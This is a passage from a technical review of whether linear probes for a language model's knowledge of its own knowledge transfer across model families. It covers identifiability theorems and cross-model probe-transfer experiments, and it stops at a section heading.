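Two such models can have different $f$ and $g$ and still make the same predictions. If we multiply every $f(x)$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and every $g(y)$ by $M^{-\top}$ (the inverse of its transpose), all the products $f(x) \cdot g(y)$ stay the same. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, $f$ and $g$ can differ only in this way between models that make the same predictions.

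The proof is short. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and write $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$. Then

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot g_0(y).$$

If a second model, written with tildes, makes the same predictions, then $f(x) \cdot g_0(y) = \tilde f(x) \cdot \tilde g_0(y)$ for every text and token. Now take $d$ tokens whose vectors $g_0(y)$ are linearly independent and make them the columns of a matrix $L$. This gives $L^\top f(x) = \tilde L^\top \tilde f(x)$, and therefore

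$$f(x) = M \tilde f(x), \qquad M = L^{-\top} \tilde L^\top .$$

The same matrix works for every text. Each condition of the theorem has a job in this proof:

- The two models must share a vocabulary, because the proof compares their probabilities for the same token.
- Those probabilities must be exactly equal after every text, including for tokens that almost never occur.
- The vectors $f(x)$ and $g_0(y)$ must each span all $d$ dimensions, which the literature calls diversity. If the token vectors missed a dimension, that part of the activation would never affect a prediction and could hold anything.
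- The models must have the same width $d$, or $M$ would not be an invertible square matrix.

Diversity is easy to satisfy in practice. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Marconato and colleagues also prove a version without the last two conditions. That version relates different models' activations only in the parts that affect predictions, so a knowledge signal stored elsewhere could take any form.

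If $f(x) = M\tilde f(x)$, then $w \cdot f(x) + b = (M^\top w) \cdot \tilde f(x) + b$. Every linear probe on one model therefore has a counterpart on the other that gives each question the same score, and so has the same AUROC.

The theorem also makes the capacity hypothesis precise. If two models are trained on the same distribution of text, can represent it exactly and reach the lowest possible loss, their predictions both equal that distribution and therefore each other, so the theorem applies. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why this may fail. A model's fixed width limits what it can express, and the formula never assigns a probability of exactly zero, although some strings never occur in real text. Competing developers also train on different collections of text, so their models learn to match different distributions.

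### When predictions are only close

Real models' predictions are similar at best, so it matters whether similar predictions imply similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that they need not. The answer depends on how one measures closeness. A small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra log loss from using one model's predictions when the other's are correct, does not guarantee similar representations.

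The construction starts with a model in which each text's activation points closest to the vector of its most likely token. The second model assigns the same vectors to different tokens and moves each text's activation to match the new vector of its most likely token. Both models therefore give each text the same most likely token and differ only in how they rank the unlikely ones. Lengthening the token vectors pushes the probabilities of the unlikely tokens toward zero, so the two models' output distributions become nearly identical. In a simulation, the KL divergence between them fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew. The mean canonical correlation between the models' representations, which is 1 when a linear map connects two representations exactly, never rose above 0.001.

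Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in small image classifiers, which they trained several times with two-dimensional final representations. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55.

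A follow-up contains a positive result. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the raw scores $f(x) \cdot g(y)$ before the model converts them into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough, their final representations must be nearly linear transformations of each other, and a concept that a linear probe can read in one is approximately readable in the other. They also bound the logit distance by the KL divergence:

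$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest probability that either model gives any token. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier at least 23 million. Even a tiny difference in log loss therefore guarantees nothing useful.

In an experiment with bird images, researchers trained a teacher network to recognize 33 classes of bird and, separately, 33 attributes such as crest color. They then trained student networks to copy only its class predictions. Students that minimized KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on them identified the attributes barely more often than chance (about 3%). When students instead matched the teacher's logits under one version of the loss, attribute accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

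This is a serious problem for the argument from a shared training task, because developers train language models on log loss, not logit distance. However, confidence directly affects a language model's loss, whereas the attributes were not needed to name the birds. Two good models must therefore both contain information about their confidence, but log loss hardly constrains where that information lies relative to everything else they represent.

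Wider networks may be more likely to learn similar representations. On a synthetic task, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) found that networks with wider layers, up to 256 neurons, made more similar predictions and had more similar representations. This fits the capacity hypothesis, though those networks are far smaller than language models.

### From the last layer to the middle

The theorem covers $f(x)$, the final activation, but the clearest signals for known entities are in middle layers. Middle layers often outperform final layers on other tasks too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites results on 32 text-embedding tasks in which they did so consistently, sometimes by 16%.

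Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers at a price. They assume that training determines the network's outputs and that the layers after the chosen one roughly preserve distances. If those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, the chosen layer is the same in every optimal training run up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

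$$\epsilon = c \sqrt{2L + L^2}\, \Delta,$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on $L$. The error is zero if the later layers preserve distances exactly, but a distortion of only 1% already makes it $0.14\, c\Delta$. The later layers of a language model presumably distort distances much more, since their job is to turn a name and a question into a particular next token. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to test.

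Different vocabularies also complicate comparisons across model families, since Llama and Qwen divide text into different tokens. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that their result could extend to the tokens two models share, but do not prove it. Researchers have measured similarity between models with different tokenizers, so the lack of a theorem does not mean that such models differ.

### A linear map or a rotation

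Even where the theorem applies, $M$ can be any invertible matrix, so it can stretch some directions more than others. In the toy model, known entities are at (1, 0), unknown ones are at (0, 1) and the anchor is at (3, 4). The cosine with the anchor is 0.6 for known entities and 0.8 for unknown ones. Doubling the first coordinate of every point moves the anchor to (6, 4) and changes the cosines to 0.83 and 0.55. A probe that had learned "lower cosine means known" would then rank every case backwards. Both models contain the same information, and a researcher who knew the linear map could transfer the probe perfectly, but a rotation or a set of angles would not be enough.

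Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show that this weakness comes from next-token prediction itself. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is a network trained to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing without making all its embeddings alike. They prove that, in an idealized world, separately trained JEPAs learn the same embedding up to a rotation if their training pairs connect the same states of the world and the best solution is unique up to rotation. Next-token prediction similarly pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation, but it determines the embedding at best up to an invertible linear map.

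In next-token training, both members of a pair also come from the same document, so they share the author's wording and style as well as the subject. Balestriero and LeCun suggest this is why language models only partly align with vision models. In their experiments with photo captions, the pictured scene accounted for 80% of the main directions in a JEPA trained on different captions of the same photo, and 61% in a next-token model. This is less of a problem when comparing two language models, because both can learn regularities of wording, but by the same reasoning their agreement should depend on how similar their training texts are.

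Another of their results is more worrying for self-knowledge. The theory suggests that small differences between training pairs have little effect on the dominant directions of a JEPA's representation, but that weaker directions need not align at all. When Balestriero and LeCun rotated a text JEPA's embedding onto an image model's, the correlation was 0.70 along the text embedding's strongest direction and about 0.1 by the sixtieth. They note that noise in the weak directions would produce the same pattern. If a knowledge signal accounts for little of the variation in a model's activations, good overall alignment may be weak evidence that other models share that signal.

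Language models' representations are nevertheless more similar than the theorem requires. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) represented each word at a chosen layer by the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word at that point or later in the text. They compared 23 base models from five families. In late layers, the average CKA between models of different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Similarity rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then leveled off, a smaller rise than the capacity hypothesis suggests.

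They then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding a word's vector to a model's activations changes the probabilities of thousands of other words. In late layers, the changes caused by a rotated vector had a correlation of 0.72 with those caused by the receiving model's own vector. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation recovered 92% of its performance. Most of the shortfall arose because the two models used different scales along different axes.

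The architecture is part of the explanation. Before each block of a language model reads the activations, a normalization step rescales them to a standard length. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the next block can compensate for it exactly, but it can't compensate for uneven stretching. This makes the angles within each model meaningful, but it doesn't make two models' angles agree. Murphy and Brostow offer only a conjecture to explain that agreement, the Platonic hypothesis itself. Their finding is good evidence that many word directions correspond across model families, but it isn't also evidence for the cause. They did not test a known/unknown direction.

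Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared the difference between two concepts, such as dog minus cat, across models. They first whitened the activations, rescaling them so that every direction had equal variance, and then fitted one rotation. Concept differences in separate language models had an average cosine of 0.91, while the positions of single concepts had 0.36. This is encouraging for probes, because a known/unknown direction is also a difference between groups of points. However, whitening reduces any invertible linear relation to a rotation, so the result doesn't show that the angles agreed before whitening.

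Shang and colleagues also separated a component that aligns across models from one that does not, and interpreted the second as the models' particular capabilities. Whether a model can recall a fact might belong to either component, since the content of the question is the same for all models but success in recalling the answer depends on the model.

### The same coding with different known facts

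The hardest problem for these theorems is specific to self-knowledge. They assume that two models make equal predictions, but models that know different facts will differ on the questions that test this knowledge. If model A has learned where a minor-league player was born and model B has not, A might give the right town a probability of 95% and B 5%. If two models did make equal predictions everywhere, they would know the same facts, and a probe would have nothing model-specific to detect.

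A weaker requirement, that a chosen set of probes produce the same family of scores on two models given the same inputs, has the same problem. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that when this requirement is met, a linear map connects the parts of the two activation spaces that the probes can read, even if the rest differs. They used this approach to move safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labels from Mistral. The requirement works for properties of the text, such as its language, because they are the same for both models. But "known to A" and "known to B" are different properties and give different scores.

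The best reply is the possibility raised earlier, that two models use the same code for "known" but apply it to different names. The multitask pressure gives this reply some support, because the signal serves a similar function in every model. Whichever names a model knows, its later layers should look up the attributes of a known name and fall back on general frequencies for an unknown one.

A simple model makes the reply precise. Let $s(x)$ be what both models represent about question $x$, such as its topic. Let $k_A(x)$ be 1 if A knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't, and likewise $k_B(x)$ for B. If the models share a code, their activations are

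$$h_A(x) = s(x) + k_A(x)\, v, \qquad h_B(x) = R\big(s(x) + k_B(x)\, v\big),$$

where $v$ is the "known" direction and $R$ is a rotation. If we know $R$, we can carry A's probe to B, where it will read $k_B$, the facts that B knows. The signal transfers even though the two lists differ.

Researchers have to estimate $R$ from activations, usually by matching the two models question by question. Along $v$, the match depends on how often $k_A$ and $k_B$ agree. Suppose each model knows half the answers and $s(x)$ carries no information about which ones. If they agree on 80% of the questions, the correlation between $k_A$ and $k_B$ is 0.6, which helps to line up the two "known" directions. If they agree on only 50%, the correlation is zero and matching questions gives no direct information about where B's "known" direction lies, so transfer could fail even though the models share a code.

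Real models probably agree well above chance, since most of them know LeBron James and none should know Wilson Brown. But both models might represent how obscure a name is, which would be part of $s(x)$, rather than whether they know it. A probe trained on A could learn to detect obscurity, and it would then transfer well and predict many of B's failures without using $k_B$. Questions that only one model can answer distinguish the two possibilities, because a probe for obscurity can't identify which model knows the answer.

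## Experiments that carry a probe from one model family to another

The theorems don't settle whether real models represent "known" in the same way. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by training a probe on one model and applying it to another. The probes often work across model families, sometimes with almost no loss in performance. But they score highest on labels that have little to do with whether a model knows the answer, and results are more mixed for labels closer to self-knowledge.

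### A frozen probe on shared anchors

Bakker and Louizos ran the broadest set of tests. Their trivia experiments used six chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models from Meta, three Qwen models from Alibaba and one model from Mistral. They took multiple-choice questions with two or four options from three datasets. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, SciQ covers science, and the part of MMLU they used covers general knowledge.

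The researchers used the anchor method to get 300 angles for each question in each model. They trained a linear probe on the angles from one model (the source), then ran it unchanged on the angles from another (the target). They also took the averages for rescaling the inputs from the source, and used the target's labels only to score the probe.

Six models give 30 ordered pairs of source and target. Some sources produce better probes than others, so Bakker and Louizos also tested a calibrated version. For each target, they chose the source probe that did best on the other models in the pool, again without using the target's labels. They then calculated how much of the target's own above-chance AUROC the transferred probe kept:

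$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - 0.5}.$$

Here "own" means an anchored probe trained on the target itself. The calibrated results, averaged over datasets, were:

| Label | Own probe | Transferred probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model chooses (trivia) | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Correct option (trivia) | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
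| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Whether the model's solution will be correct (mathematics) | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The trivia probes also worked on models from three other families: OLMo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The probes' AUROC for identifying the correct option was between 0.902 and 0.944, at least as high as the average within the original pool.

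The anchors are essential to this transfer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and equally wide activations, so a probe trained on one model's raw activations can run on the other's. Such probes averaged 0.480 on trivia and 0.497 on safety, about the same as guessing. One scored 0.196, so it ranked most pairs backwards, much like the probe in the toy example with a 180-degree rotation. With anchors, probes transferred between the same two models averaged 0.940 on trivia.

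Bakker and Louizos also measured how much two models share the same layout of anchors. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match 600 safety prompts across models using only the distances among the prompts. They recovered 20.7% of the matches, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Recovery was better within a family (20.6% and 46.8% on the two safety datasets) than across families (10.3% and 5.3%). Family made less difference to the safety probes, which averaged 0.849 within a family and 0.808 across families. Linear CKA, a similarity measure dominated by the largest patterns in the activations, did not reliably predict which transfers would succeed.

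### What the trivia and safety labels measure

The near-perfect result for the chosen option shows that different models represent their upcoming answer in compatible ways. It isn't evidence about self-knowledge, because a model that is guessing also chooses an option.

Predicting which option is correct is different from predicting whether the model knows the answer. Bakker and Louizos shuffled the options at random, so whether the model knows an answer is unrelated to whether that answer is A or B. Even if a model had a perfect signal of whether it knows each answer, a probe that used only this signal would score 0.5. Conversely, if a model knew every answer, the signal would be the same on every question, yet a probe could still predict the correct option perfectly.

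The transferred probes may mostly detect which option the target model favors. A probe that did only this, and gave a plain A or B, would have an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy when the two letters are equally common. The comparison for two-option questions is suggestive:

| Dataset | Average accuracy of the six models | Transferred AUROC for the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 95.8% | 0.993 |
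| MMLU | 87.4% | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 0.731 |

The AUROC is somewhat higher than the accuracy in each case, as expected if the probe also detects how strongly the model favors its option. Across all 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the average AUROC of the probes transferred to it was 0.976.

This would also explain most of the failure on two-option TruthfulQA, where models' own probes averaged 0.891 and transferred probes averaged 0.731. The worst target was Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly. Probes transferred to it averaged 0.464, but a probe that read its choices perfectly would have scored only about 0.56. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that its geometry differs from the other models'.

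Llama-3.2-3B's own probe remained strong, however, so its activations contain information about the correct option that its choices don't reflect. Some of this information may be specific to TruthfulQA. When Bakker and Louizos trained an anchored probe on SciQ and tested it on TruthfulQA within the same model, its AUROC averaged 0.740. Changing the dataset therefore lowered AUROC about as much as changing the model. They also removed the instructions from the trivia prompts, leaving only the question and its options. The models' own anchored probes lost 8.1 points on average (a point is 0.01 of AUROC), while calibrated transferred probes changed by 1.1. They tentatively suggest that a model's own probe relies on brittle features that a transferred probe can't use.

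A similar pattern appeared among Llama models of different sizes. On a larger set of MMLU questions, a probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe. A probe trained on the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 0.505 on the smaller one. The smaller model's own probe reached only 0.682, so there was little information about the correct option for a probe to find.

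For the safety task, Llama Guard 3 judged whether each reply was safe. The label therefore depends on what the model wrote, and two models can write different replies to the same prompt. The transfer is useful to anyone building safety monitors, but the label doesn't measure knowledge, because a model can know how to answer a question that it should refuse. The trivia and safety results support the idea that models share much of their geometry, and they show that the anchor method can carry a probe across families, but they don't show that the models share a known/unknown signal.

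### Predicting whether this model will be right

The mathematics task is the only one of the four in which the probe predicts whether the model being tested will succeed. Several of the trivia models solved too few problems to train a reliable probe, so Bakker and Louizos used a different set of models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each comes from a different developer, so every transfer is between model families.

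Each model wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The probe used activations averaged over the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Bakker and Louizos trained it on 2,000 problems and tested it on 500 others. The transferred probe scored 0.780, compared with 0.818 for an anchored probe trained on the target. An ordinary probe trained on one layer of the target scored 0.779, so the transferred probe's score is a strong result for a probe trained without the target's labels.

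The loss from transfer is larger at a fixed error rate. If a monitor is allowed to approve 10% of the incorrect solutions, the target model's own anchored probe approves 49.1% of the correct ones, and the transferred probe approves 38.7%. Transfer still worked when the dataset changed too, to the easier word problems of GSM8K. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.753 for an anchored probe when only the dataset changed.

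This is the best evidence these experiments give for the hypothesis, because the label varies between models. Among test solutions that reached 128 tokens, 85.1% of Qwen3-4B's and 43.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's were correct, so the two models must have had different outcomes on roughly 40% of the problems. Usama and Chang used the same kind of label on reasoning problems and got a transfer result of 66%.

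The score could still have more than one explanation. By the 128th token, a model has begun its solution, and its activations may reflect a promising start or an early mistake. A probe could also rank problems by how hard they are for all the models, which would give a good AUROC even if one model solved twice as many problems as another. Bakker and Louizos report no separate score for the problems on which two models had different outcomes.

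The clearest failure also occurred on this task. The same probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787 (0.785 with half the training problems). GPT-OSS-20B therefore has a detectable signal of whether it will succeed, but the other models' probes can't detect it. Trivia probes transferred to this model very well, so the anchor method had not failed completely.

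GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the mathematics tests with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network's blocks. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may have contributed, but they can't separate its effect from those of other differences in design and training. The first 128 tokens may also serve a different purpose in GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers ran at medium reasoning effort. If it uses those tokens for preliminary reasoning while the other models start on a written solution, the averages would describe different stages of the work. Probing all five models at the end of the problem, before they write anything, would test this.

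### Reading the question before any answer

*FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented in 2025 at the language-processing conference EMNLP, probes the model at exactly that stage. Its label is also close to self-knowledge, since it records whether this particular model will fail to give the requested fact.

Four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-1.5B) were asked questions with short factual answers. A reply counted as a failure if it contained none of the accepted answers, so declining to answer was also a failure. This suits a test of self-knowledge, because a model that declines has usually not recalled the fact. The models failed on 72.2% of the questions.

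The probe, a small neural network, reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same model, using a middle layer, the results were:

| Questions | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities of varying popularity) | 0.865–0.903 |
| EntityQuestions (simple facts about entities) | 0.850–0.864 |
| Natural Questions (questions from real users) | 0.689–0.716 |

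On PopQA, the entity's Wikipedia page views predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.679 to 0.790, so the probes detect more than fame as page views measure it. The probes may still detect other things that make a question hard for every model.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models share a pattern because one probe trained on all four does about as well on each as a probe trained on that model alone. The argument has a gap. Let $P_i(y \mid x)$ be the chance of failure given activation $x$ in model $i$. For the combined data, the correct prediction is

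$$P_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \sum_i \beta_i(x)\, P_i(y \mid x),$$

where $\beta_i(x)$ is the probability that activation $x$ came from model $i$. If the four models' activations lie in separate regions, $\beta_i(x)$ is 1 for the model that produced $x$ and 0 for the others. The combined probe can then apply a different rule in each region and match every individual probe, even if the rules have nothing in common. The test is informative only where the regions overlap, and separately trained models may have little overlap in raw coordinates.

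Transfer is a better test. When Wang and colleagues applied a probe directly to another model, they found the results unsatisfactory, as one would expect without alignment. They then retrained it with an extra penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two clouds of points. In its simplest version, which worked well here, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \lVert \bar z_S - \bar z_T \rVert^2,$$

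where $\bar z_S$ and $\bar z_T$ are the averages of the features that the probe's first layers extract from the source and target. The probe has to predict the source's failures while keeping these two averages close. Training uses the target's activations but none of its labels.

Wang and colleagues report that the adapted probe works well on the target model, and better when the two models are of similar size. Their method meets the condition that alignment should not use knowledge labels. But they changed the probe for each target, so their result is less direct than that of Bakker and Louizos, who left theirs frozen. Matching the averages works best if both models fail on a similar share of the questions. If one fails far more often, its average should differ, and forcing the averages to match could obscure the signal.

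The adaptation worked better when each small batch of training data contained the same questions for both models. With different questions, some of the distance between the two models' averages comes from the questions. However, using the same questions makes the method depend on the two models responding to them in related ways.

### Detectors that read the finished answer

The remaining experiments use probes to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The probes take activations from the answer's tokens, so they can detect signs of an error that appear only after the question ends.

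In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) introduced a detector called LOTUS and moved it between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. LOTUS compresses the activations of nine layers into 896 numbers per answer, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) uses them to predict whether the answer is false. LOTUS learns the compression separately for each model, so the 896 numbers from one model don't correspond in any fixed way to those from the other.

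To align them, Sharma and colleagues had the source model read answers that the target model had written. This gave two descriptions of each answer, $\phi_t$ from the target and $\phi_s$ from the source. They fitted a linear map

$$\phi_s \approx W\phi_t + b$$

by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. The fit used no information about which answers were true. At test time, only the target model processed the answer, and the map converted its 896 numbers into the form that the source's detector expected.

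| Source and target | Dataset | Trained on target | Transferred with map | Transferred without map | With map, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 | 0.807 |
| Qwen to Llama | TyDiQA-GP | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 | 0.784 |
| Llama to Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 | 0.782 |
| Llama to Qwen | TyDiQA-GP | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 | 0.851 |

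With the ridge map, the transferred detector came within 1.78 to 6.03 points of one trained on the target model's labels. A ridge map can stretch some directions more than others, so this result is evidence that the models share a linear structure, but not necessarily that the angles between directions are the same.

Each model wrote ten answers to every question. The last column gives the within-question AUROC, which compares true answers only with false answers to the same question. A detector that measured only question difficulty would score 0.5, so difficulty can't explain the scores of 0.782 to 0.851.

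But this control changes what the test measures. Once a model has written an answer, another model could judge whether it is true by reading the same text, so the detector may recognize false statements in general, whichever model wrote them. In TyDiQA-GP, each question also comes with a passage that contains the answer, so a mistake there usually means that the model misread the passage, not that it failed to remember a fact. The TruthfulQA results are closer to a test of what a model has learned, although there too the detector may be recognizing false statements in general.

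ACT-ViT, the detector introduced in *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025), uses a different kind of alignment. It treats a model's activations as an image, with layers as rows and tokens as columns, and processes them with a type of network designed for vision. A separate linear adapter for each model converts that model's activations into a common format, and the rest of the detector is the same for all models.

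The detector was tested on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with five datasets for each model. In the hardest test, it was trained on two of the models, then its shared part was frozen and only a new adapter was trained for the third. It beat the best baseline in 13 of 15 cases, with differences ranging from −1.30 to +6.70 points. Its AUROC ranged from 0.689 to 0.976.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the new adapter on labels from the third model, so this result isn't the kind of transfer the hypothesis requires. Such an adapter could succeed even if each model arranged its error signal differently. The result still suggests that the frozen part had learned something reusable. Repeating the test with an untrained frozen part would show how much that learning contributed.

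Bar-Shalom and colleagues also found that the best place to look for errors differs between models. For questions about film roles, a simple probe worked best in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral but in the final layers of Qwen. Mistral's best position was the first token of the answer, at layer 14. Using that position in the other two models lowered the probe's score by about 7 points. A probe that fails at a fixed layer may therefore have been in the wrong place, a problem that Bakker and Louizos avoided by using all layers together.

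Without labels or a fitted map from one model to the other, transfer of these detectors is harder. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, looked for features that would work on a new model with no adaptation at all. In a preliminary test, they converted activations to a common format and computed a relation between each pair of tokens $t$ and $t'$ at a given layer:

$$R(t, t') = e^{-|t - t'|/\tau}\, \lVert h_t - h_{t'} \rVert .$$

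The relation between two tokens is the distance between their activations, with less weight for tokens that are far apart in the text. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The researchers used these relations to form a weighted average of the activations, and trained a detector on it in one model.

Across five pairs of models, this detector's AUROC on the target model was 0.62 to 0.67, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for a detector trained on raw activations. The sets of nearest neighbors also overlapped more between models, at 17–30% instead of 3–11%. Simple relations between tokens therefore carry some signal across models, but so far the improvement is modest. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, scored about 0.63 without any training. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question from the new model and measures how much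 their meanings vary, did better than the detector, scoring about 0.75 without using activations.

Deng and colleagues then built a full detector, CHORD, which learns relations among layers, tokens and groups of features. They tested it on eight models from three families, each time training on two families and testing on the third, and report that it outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. Their label is less suitable for studying self-knowledge than Wang and colleagues' because it counts "I don't know" as a truthful answer. The "truthful" group therefore mixes questions that the model can answer with questions that it recognizes it can't.

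### The experiments compared

| Experiment | Label | Alignment | Target labels used in training | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and Louizos, trivia | option the model chooses; correct option | angles to 300 anchors, frozen probe | none | six, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families | keeps 99.1% and 90.7% of above-chance AUROC |
| Bakker and Louizos, mathematics | whether this model's solution will be correct | the same | none | four, from four families, plus GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 against 0.818 for own probes; 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B |
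| Wang and colleagues (FacLens) | whether this model will fail to give the fact | retraining to match average features | none | four, from three families | unsatisfactory without adaptation, works well with it |
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues (ACT-ViT) | whether the written answer is correct | linear adapter for each model | yes | three, from three families | beats the best baseline in 13 of 15 cases |
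| Sharma and colleagues (LOTUS) | whether the written answer is false | ridge map fitted on paired answers | none | two, from two families | within 1.78 to 6.03 points of a detector trained on the target |
| Deng and colleagues (CHORD), preliminary test | whether the written answer is false; abstaining counts as truthful | relations between tokens | none | five source–target pairs | 0.62–0.67, against 0.47–0.52 for raw activations |

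The scores in the last column cannot be used to rank the methods, because the labels, questions and models all differ. Bakker and Louizos have the strongest design, with a frozen probe and a simple alignment that uses no labels, but Wang and colleagues have the most suitable label, since they ask about factual recall before the model has written anything. Running the anchor method on Wang and colleagues' questions and labels would test the hypothesis more directly than any of these experiments.

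All the models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and read their activations. Most have between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters, and the largest, two Llama models, have 70 billion. The strongest models of 2026 are untested. If the capacity hypothesis is right, they should be more alike than these smaller models, but the failure on GPT-OSS-20B is a reason not to assume that a probe for one would work on another. Their developers could check this with little effort by using the anchor method.

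## The view that shared questions and shared training data explain the transfer

Two models can answer the same questions correctly without representing their own knowledge in the same way. Developers train language models on overlapping text, so the models mostly learn and miss the same facts. A transferred probe might therefore succeed by detecting obscure names or difficult subjects, which any competent model probably represents, even if the two models share no signal for "known".

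This view assumes less than the convergent-representation hypothesis because it requires models to share geometry only for ordinary content, such as names and topics. Murphy and Brostow's rotated word vectors are good evidence that they do. The two accounts make different predictions about questions that one model can answer and another can't.

### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a model's errors can be predicted from the questions alone. They used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector, then trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama's activations, but the classifier's AUROC was still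 between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

Part of the explanation is that Llama does much better in some subjects than in others, so a classifier can predict many of its errors just by recognizing the subject. Yes/no questions are also easier to guess than open ones. Some datasets also have incomplete answer keys. One, for example, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that names another of his fields is marked wrong. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

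Seo and colleagues then removed some of these shortcuts. They dropped the yes/no questions from Mintaka, a set of general-knowledge questions. In both Mintaka and ParaRel, which asks for simple facts about entities, they also split the data so that the test questions came from subject areas absent from training. The table compares the classifier with a small neural network trained on Llama's own activations:

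| Questions | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC from Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka, new subject areas and no yes/no questions | 0.616 | 0.728 |

On the original ParaRel questions, predictions from Llama's activations score only 6 points higher than predictions from a tiny encoder that sees only the question. On new subject areas the gap is 13 points, although both scores are much lower. Seo and colleagues treat this gap as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. That is generous, because any large language model can probably tell which entities are obscure, and a tiny encoder can't. The gap may therefore partly reflect question difficulty, and a fairer comparison would replace the encoder with another large model.

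### How agreement inflates a score

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and they are both right or both wrong on 80 of them. A probe that detects only a question's difficulty makes the same prediction for both models. At best, it is correct for both on all 80 of those questions. On each of the other 20, one model is right and the other is wrong, so the prediction is correct for exactly one of them. The probe therefore gets at most 160 + 20 = 180 of its 200 predictions right. That is 90% accuracy overall, but only 50% on the questions where the models differ.

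If the models agree on a share $a$ of the questions, the highest average accuracy that such a probe can reach is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

AUROC can hide even more disagreement. Suppose one model solves the easiest 43 of 100 problems and another solves the easiest 85, close to the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B in Bakker and Louizos's mathematics test. Ranking the problems by difficulty would give both models an AUROC of 1.0, although one solves 42 problems that the other doesn't.

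### A model's own activations against another model's

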